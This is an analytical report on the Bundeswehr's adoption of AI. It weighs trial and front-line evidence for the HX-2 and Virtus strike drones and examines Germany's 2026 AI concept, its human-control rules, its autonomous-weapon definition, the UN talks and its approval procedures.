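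The exercise also provided some evidence on jamming. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, told Axios that soldiers had used the HX-2 for reconnaissance as well as strikes, because it could find and track targets with its onboard software and "fly even under jamming". Miller was relaying users' accounts, but he represents a possible customer and has no obvious reason to promote the product. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* calls the jamming result the one that matters and these ranges the closest peacetime stand-in for Ukraine. That may be too generous, as the accounts omit how strong the jamming was, which signals it affected and how many of the 17 flights it covered.

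Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) notes that resistance to jamming does not protect the drone from decoys, camouflage, smoke or bad weather. Any camera-guided weapon has these weaknesses.

The best-designed trial was the European Defence Agency's contest for strike drones in Portugal in the autumn of 2026. More than 140 organisations expressed interest and the agency chose five finalists, including Helsing. The European Defence Agency's *EDA names five finalists for loitering munition challenge* (2026) describes how soldiers from EU countries were to judge all five drones in the same scenarios, from planning the mission to assessing the damage. The front-line reports lack this kind of comparison. The agency stresses that the contest is not a procurement and promises no contracts. Stark was not among the ten companies that won prizes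 in the first round, though the agency does not say whether it applied.

Helsing told Janes that the HX-2 achieved a "100% strike rate" over three weeks in Portugal, including against moving targets and with satellite navigation completely jammed. It did not say how many drones it flew. The schedule in the European Defence Agency's *Sentinel Strike Challenge* set aside the first week of the contest for safety checks and less than two weeks for the trials. The contest was for drones with a range of up to 40 kilometres, less than half the range Helsing advertises for the HX-2.

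Losing satellite navigation is a real test of the HX-2's map-matching software. Bloomberg's sources complained about a different problem in Ukraine, the loss of the radio link to the operator. The agency expects to name the winners in early 2027, and its results should be more useful than Helsing's summary.

### Virtus and the live-warhead tests

The *Financial Times* reported in autumn 2025 that Stark's Virtus had missed in all four of its attempts across two trials, one with the British army and one with the German. Stark replied that crashes were a normal part of its drone development. Four attempts are even weaker evidence than 14, and by the same method the true hit rate could be as high as about 49%. Still, the misses suggest that the Virtus was not ready at the time, four months before parliament approved the purchase.

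Both drones have since passed the Bundeswehr's tests with live warheads, the Virtus in late August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November. Much of the testing took place at Meppen in north-western Germany, where the Bundeswehr's technical centre for weapons has a range of about 200 square kilometres. According to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which reproduces a Bundeswehr press text, the drones had to hit given targets reliably, and the warhead had to detonate properly and have the intended effect. According to Großwald, they flew against hard targets.

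This is the strongest official evidence so far that either drone works as a weapon. The Bundeswehr could have failed them, and the main orders depend on the full qualification, which includes these tests. The result also allows training to begin, and *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that troops should start before the end of 2026.

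The press text does not give the number of shots, the hit rate or the distances, and it does not mention jamming. The live shots mainly tested the attack from the approach to the target until the explosion. In Ukraine, most of the reported problems occurred earlier, with the catapult launch and the radio link. Other parts of the qualification may cover launching and jamming, but the Bundeswehr has not published those results.

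### Comparing the front with the range

| Drone and setting | Reported result | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HF-1, Pokrovsk area | more than 50% of targets hit | Ukrainian sergeant, to DW |
| HX-2, front-line tests, 2025 | 25% launched | German ministry presentation, seen by Bloomberg |
| HX-2, Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 (36%) | Ukrainian document, reported by Die Welt |
| HX-2, 59th Brigade | about 80% of launched drones hit | soldiers, in a Ukrainian state outlet |
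| HX-2, Lithuania, May 2026 | 15 hits in 17 (88%) | US military, via Axios |
| HX-2, Portugal, autumn 2026 | "100%", number of flights unknown | Helsing |
| Virtus, two trials, 2025 | 0 hits in 4 | *Financial Times* |
| Virtus and HX-2, live warheads, 2026 | passed, no figures published | Bundeswehr |

A range trial can show that a weapon works when testers choose the day and the target and the manufacturer can send its engineers. Only use at the front shows how often it works when the crew is tired, the sky is overcast and the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks. It is now fairly well established that the HX-2 can work, but how often it does so in combat is still an open question. The only front-line result with a published number of attempts covers 14 attempts and apparently dates from the drone's earliest period in combat.

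Almost everyone who supplies these figures has an interest in them. Helsing is selling the drone, and the German ministry has spent money on it and wants to spend more. Ukrainian units that praise it may hope for more deliveries, while those that criticise it may prefer the money to go to Ukrainian manufacturers. Statements that run against the speaker's interest therefore deserve extra weight, such as the November presentation, which came from inside the ministry that was about to buy the drone. Karpyuk's account is also fairly credible, because he described failures as well as successes and still said he would keep using the HX-2.

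### Centaur's flights in a Gripen

Centaur, Helsing's AI fighter pilot, has flown only in trials. Saab and Helsing flew it three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025 in a Gripen E, Saab's newest fighter. Saab says Centaur steered the jet through mock long-range combat, where pilots fire missiles at opponents they cannot see, and signalled to the human pilot on board when to shoot. On the third flight, the opponent was a real aircraft, an older Gripen D.

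The flights are good evidence that software trained in simulation can control a real fighter, which is difficult because a simulation never matches the aircraft exactly. But three flights are far too few to test Helsing's claim of "human-level performance in air combat". That would take many engagements against experienced pilots, with a published count of wins and losses.

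## What the Bundeswehr's own rules and plans say

Table.Briefings' *AI in the military* reported on 1 September 2025 that the Bundeswehr had approved the purchase of AI strike drones but still had no AI strategy. The defence ministry promised a concept for that autumn. In a Bundestag paper, members of parliament called Germany's position contradictory because the government wanted both to lead the world on ethical standards and to keep up with Russian and Chinese weapons. Frank Sauer, a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons, wrote that Germany lacked an up-to-date, binding strategy for autonomy in weapons.

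The AI concept took effect on 9 April 2026, about six weeks after parliament's budget committee approved the contracts with Helsing and Stark, so the critics were right about the order of events. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the defence ministry (BMVg), is the public version and is based largely on a classified one. It covers everything from office software to weapons, and its stated aim is to make responsible use of AI possible without substantially restricting or delaying it.

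The concept is good evidence of what the ministry intends, but much of it describes work still to be done. In April, the ministry had not yet written its detailed regulation on AI risks or the checklist for its regular audits.

### Human control and human interaction

The ministry requires human control over every weapon with autonomous functions. It distinguishes this control from interaction, in which a person acts during an individual engagement. It says people should take part in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but it does not require this for every use of a weapon. It says less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

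The conditions for control come from a position that Germany and France jointly promote in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The two governments consider control assured when people, among other things:

- have suitable training
- understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings affect it
- can assess and monitor its reliability
- set and validate the rules for its use
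- define the mission precisely, including its goal, target types, duration and area
- make sure through testing and certification that the weapon is reliable, safe and predictable
- carry out a legal review of the weapon
- take responsibility for the decision to use it and for any violations of the laws of war
- use it only within a responsible human chain of command.

People can meet nearly all of these conditions before launch. Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend half an hour searching a few square kilometres of open country for tanks, and the software selects one and attacks it without human approval. If the crew had the training, the drone had passed its tests and the commander answered for the result, this would probably count as human control. The ministry sets no limit on the area, the duration or the number of civilians nearby, so much depends on the rules of engagement for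 each operation.

The Bundeswehr (2026) says more simply on its website that people continue to make the important decisions and AI supports them. The concept similarly calls AI a supporting tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. This is hard to reconcile with attacks that need no human interaction, unless the important decision is the earlier one to launch the weapon on a defined mission, which is probably what the ministry means. In *Autonome Waffen*, Eckert (2026) reported in September that the government considers the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and is pressing for more leeway internationally.

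### Why the HX-2 falls outside the German definition

Germany supports international efforts to regulate or outlaw "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Which weapons this covers depends on the definition, which the ministry agreed with the foreign office and placed in a footnote. Under this definition, such a weapon is primarily intended to use lethal force solely against persons. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, without any human influence or control.

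A weapon has to meet every part of this definition, and the HX-2 seems to meet none of the demanding ones. Helsing built it to attack tanks, artillery and other equipment, so it is not aimed solely at persons, even though people inside a vehicle may die. Humans also have a good deal of influence over the attack, since a crew launches the drone at a chosen target and confirms that target beforehand. Helsing trains the software before the mission. There is no public evidence that the drone learns during one, and it cannot learn from a successful strike because the strike destroys it.

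The HX-2 would still fall outside the definition if Helsing removed the confirmation step, because people would still choose the mission and launch the drone, and its targets would still include vehicles. It is hard to think of any weapon an army would want to buy that the definition would cover. Even a drone that hunted soldiers and trucks entirely by itself would fall outside it, because its targets would include trucks. Germany's support for a ban on weapons defined this way therefore restricts very little of what the Bundeswehr can buy, and the conditions for human control are the more important limit.

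### The case for this reading, and the case against

The ministry's main argument is that an enemy may hand decisions over to machines, which would make the battlefield faster and deadlier. *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues, 2026) makes a technical argument for weapons that can decide and act by themselves inside a fixed zone, with people able to step in. The paper was written for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a think tank close to the Christian Democrats. Such weapons react faster and are less vulnerable to jamming, because a drone that must wait for a person's approval cannot act once the enemy has cut its radio link.

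Werner (2026) gives the most detailed defence in *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI*. GIDS, the Bundeswehr's think tank in Hamburg, published the paper as the author's own view. Werner points out that armies already use torpedoes and guided missiles that find and attack a target without further human help. With these weapons, a person has already identified the target and decided to attack it. With a fully autonomous drone, the person decides only to attack enemy forces of some kind within a certain area and time. Werner doubts that this difference matters much morally.

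Werner also argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. Machines lack compassion, but they also do not kill out of anger, fear or exhaustion. To show that machines might do better, Werner cites estimates that misidentification caused 50 to 70% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, while 90% of the targets proposed by Lavender, an Israeli AI system, were correct. These figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of civilian casualties and the second is a share of proposed targets. If 10% of Lavender's proposals were wrong, a list of 10,000 people would include 1,000 who were wrongly identified as targets.

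From this Werner develops "adaptive human control", under which people supervise a weapon only where and for as long as this brings a significant advantage. In Werner's view, fully autonomous attacks would be acceptable now in closed areas at sea, in the air and in space, but on land only once machines follow the laws of war better than people do. The ministry's concept makes a similar geographical distinction but is less permissive, since the ministry still wants human interaction whenever possible.

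Critics reject the idea of autonomous weapons. In *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, written for a group named after the Social Democrat Erhard Eppler, Fersen (2026) argues that only humans should control the military chain of force, from start to finish. In Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin*, the researcher Jutta Weber calls for clear limits on AI weapons and says she thinks ethical warfare with autonomous weapons is hardly possible.

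The critics have a strong practical argument based on the laws of war. An attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and both can change between launch and impact. A commander who approves an attack on tanks in an area does not know whether a bus will stop next to one of them. Werner concedes that machines still have fundamental difficulties with this judgment. The ministry sensibly responds by requiring more interaction where civilians are likely to be present, but the public concept does not specify how much more.

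The two sides also disagree about who is responsible for mistakes. Critics fear that with programmers, manufacturers and officers all involved, no one will be held responsible. Werner suggests reversing the burden of proof after a suspected violation, so that all of them would have to show they had not known of the problem. The concept assigns responsibility to people in general terms but contains no such rule.

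### The United Nations talks

The same disagreement runs through the talks held in Geneva since 2014 under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. A group of experts met from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and agreed on a non-binding text early the next morning. According to Fersen, the United States and Russia pushed for softer wording through the night, and the United States particularly wanted leeway on human judgment. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots said changes made in the last hours had considerably weakened three years of work, including the definition of an autonomous weapon and the protections for civilians.

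The text could lead to treaty negotiations, starting at the convention's review conference in November 2026 at the earliest. Sauer had thought the UN very unlikely to agree soon on guardrails that the major powers also supported, and argued that Germany should stop waiting for such an agreement. The September text does not disprove his prediction, since it binds no government.

Germany's position is between those of the campaigners and the governments that pushed for softer wording. Together with France, Germany wants all member states to commit to the conditions for human control listed above, but it does not want to require a person to approve every attack. The rules Germany favours would not affect the HX-2, with or without its confirmation step. Requiring a person to approve each target would match how crews use the drone today, but the ministry would have to rewrite its concept.

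### How an AI weapon gets approval

The European Union's AI Act, which imposes strict duties on high-risk AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The defence ministry wants to use this exemption wherever it can, because the Act's disclosure duties conflict with secrecy and its paperwork could slow the Bundeswehr's expansion. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not its user. A strike drone clearly qualifies, but AI that soldiers use to help after a flood could fall under the Act because that work is civilian. The ministry expects courts to read the exemption narrowly and tells project teams to record the purpose as early as possible.

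Exempt systems still have to pass through the ministry's own procedure:

| Step | What it involves |
| --- | --- |
| Legal weapons review | Lawyers check whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires |
| Validation | Specialists who did not work directly on the system check its accuracy, its robustness and its behaviour when something fails |
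| Testing | High-risk systems must pass "zero-failure tests"; other tests measure general quality |
| Conformity check | The Bundeswehr checks the system against laws, ethical norms and NATO's principles for responsible AI |
| Permission for use | The Bundeswehr may not put the system into service without it |

The ministry asks for validation by qualified staff who were not directly involved in development, but a different team at the manufacturer might meet that condition.

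A zero-failure test is presumably a set of cases in which the system must not make a single mistake. A system that passes 300 representative cases without an error could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The ministry does not give a minimum number of cases. It writes that the Bundeswehr must create these tests for each AI system it "develops or develops further", so it is unclear whether a finished product such as the HX-2 needs them.

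Frequent updates are likely to be the hardest part. Russia changes its jamming methods constantly, and the contracts with Helsing and Stark require both firms to keep improving their drones. Under the concept, every retrained model must be validated again, and any substantial change needs a new conformity check. The ministry also wants weapons software to adapt often, even during a mission. It can validate updates at that pace only if each validation takes days rather than months, so it wants to automate much of the testing. It has not yet shown that this works for a weapon.

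### Closed software and dependence on suppliers

The ministry wants to avoid closed, proprietary software "where possible". The Bundeswehr should be able to run its AI systems without unwanted outside influence, develop them further with its own data and understand how the algorithms work. ntv's *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können* (2026) reported in July that the Bundeswehr wants open software architectures in all future arms orders, so that it can add AI to weapons faster.

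The concept names neither Helsing nor the American company Palantir, and "where possible" still allows purchases from both. But the concept is a bigger obstacle for Palantir. The ministry's list of risks includes dependence on a supplier, loss of control over data, and foreign laws that could force a company to hand over information. Helsing avoids most of the last risk because it is German, but its software can be just as closed as Palantir's. In one case, Helsing did hand over source code as the ministry wanted, for MissionOSBw, the core of the planned combat cloud. There is no public sign that it has done the same for the HX-2.

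General Michael Vetter, who heads the ministry department that approved the concept, explained why the Bundeswehr insists on its own operating system for drones in an interview with Locker and Brink (2026), *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie*. The title is Vetter's phrase and means "sovereignty does not mean autarky". If the Bundeswehr owns the layer that connects drones with other systems, it can keep buying from private companies and replace one of them more easily. This would suit a purchase with three competing strike drones, but it would suit Helsing less because Helsing also sells software that links drones and other sensors.

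### AI beyond strike drones

The best-known project is Uranos KI, a surveillance network intended first for the German armoured brigade in Lithuania. It combines data from radars, drones, cameras and other reconnaissance sources in or near real time, and searches the data for patterns that point to enemy units. It is meant to give soldiers a better picture with less information to sort through. In a later stage, the Bundeswehr wants to connect Uranos KI to weapons so that an attack can follow quickly once someone has identified and chosen a target. Werner does not name the companies building the network. For the foreseeable future, Werner expects such systems only to recommend actions, which a soldier would then confirm.

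In 2027, the same brigade is due to receive a network that links reconnaissance drones with strike drones. The Bundeswehr first tested it in the Altmark region in December 2025. Spartanat's *Test of an AI powered drone network* (2026) reports that drones hit fixed and moving targets in a second series of tests at Ohrdruf, which used more complex scenarios, and that the project was on schedule in April. Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions* describes what appears to be one of these trials. Stark supplied its Virtus drone and its command software, Minerva, and Quantum Systems supplied the Vector reconnaissance drone. The aim was to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, but neither account gives the time this took.

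The Bundeswehr already flies the Vector, while Helsing's radar software for the Eurofighter is not yet in the aircraft. The ministry also plans a common AI infrastructure, in which a central cloud would train and store models, send them to vehicles, aircraft and ships, and receive data back for the next version. As of April, the cloud service had not been built. The ministry writes that the Bundeswehr is only beginning to exploit AI's potential.

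### What holds adoption back

Werner, writing from outside the ministry, similarly judges that all the AI systems the Bundeswehr uses so far are only an evolution of older capabilities, because people still control or supervise them, the Bundeswehr buys too few, or both. One example is the navy's plan for missile ships with little or no crew. Werner thinks they could change naval warfare, but the navy wants only three, and some of those would always be in maintenance. An uncrewed ship that lost its radio link would also be nearly useless unless it could navigate and defend itself alone.

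Werner blames conservative thinking, unresolved ethical doubts and the large number of offices that deal with AI. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues put more weight on data and procedure. Their paper grew out of a workshop in October 2025 with 53 experts from Germany and Estonia. It describes scattered data that the Bundeswehr cannot easily combine, poor detection of small drones at low altitude and a shortage of computing power. Ideas face a "valley of death" of several years before they are put to use. Leaders are overcautious and tolerate few mistakes, and the administration hardly uses AI although it is short of staff.

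The concept responds cautiously to the problem of scattered offices. It creates two chief AI officers, one for the ministry's whole area of responsibility and one for the Bundeswehr. The first sets the strategic direction and chairs a council, and the second coordinates projects and sits on the council. The council can write principles, strategies and regulations for AI and keeps an overview of projects. But the ministry states that the new structure must not interfere with existing responsibilities, and the officers' listed duties don't include the power to order or stop a purchase. Werner wants to centralise AI planning and development as far as possible, which would be a much larger change.

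Both papers argue for more military AI, and neither measures how much each obstacle slows the Bundeswehr. Their complaint about procedure only partly applies to the strike drones. The ministry went from trial contracts to framework contracts in ten months, which is fast for a German weapons purchase. Most of the remaining delay comes from testing drones that were not finished when the ministry chose them.
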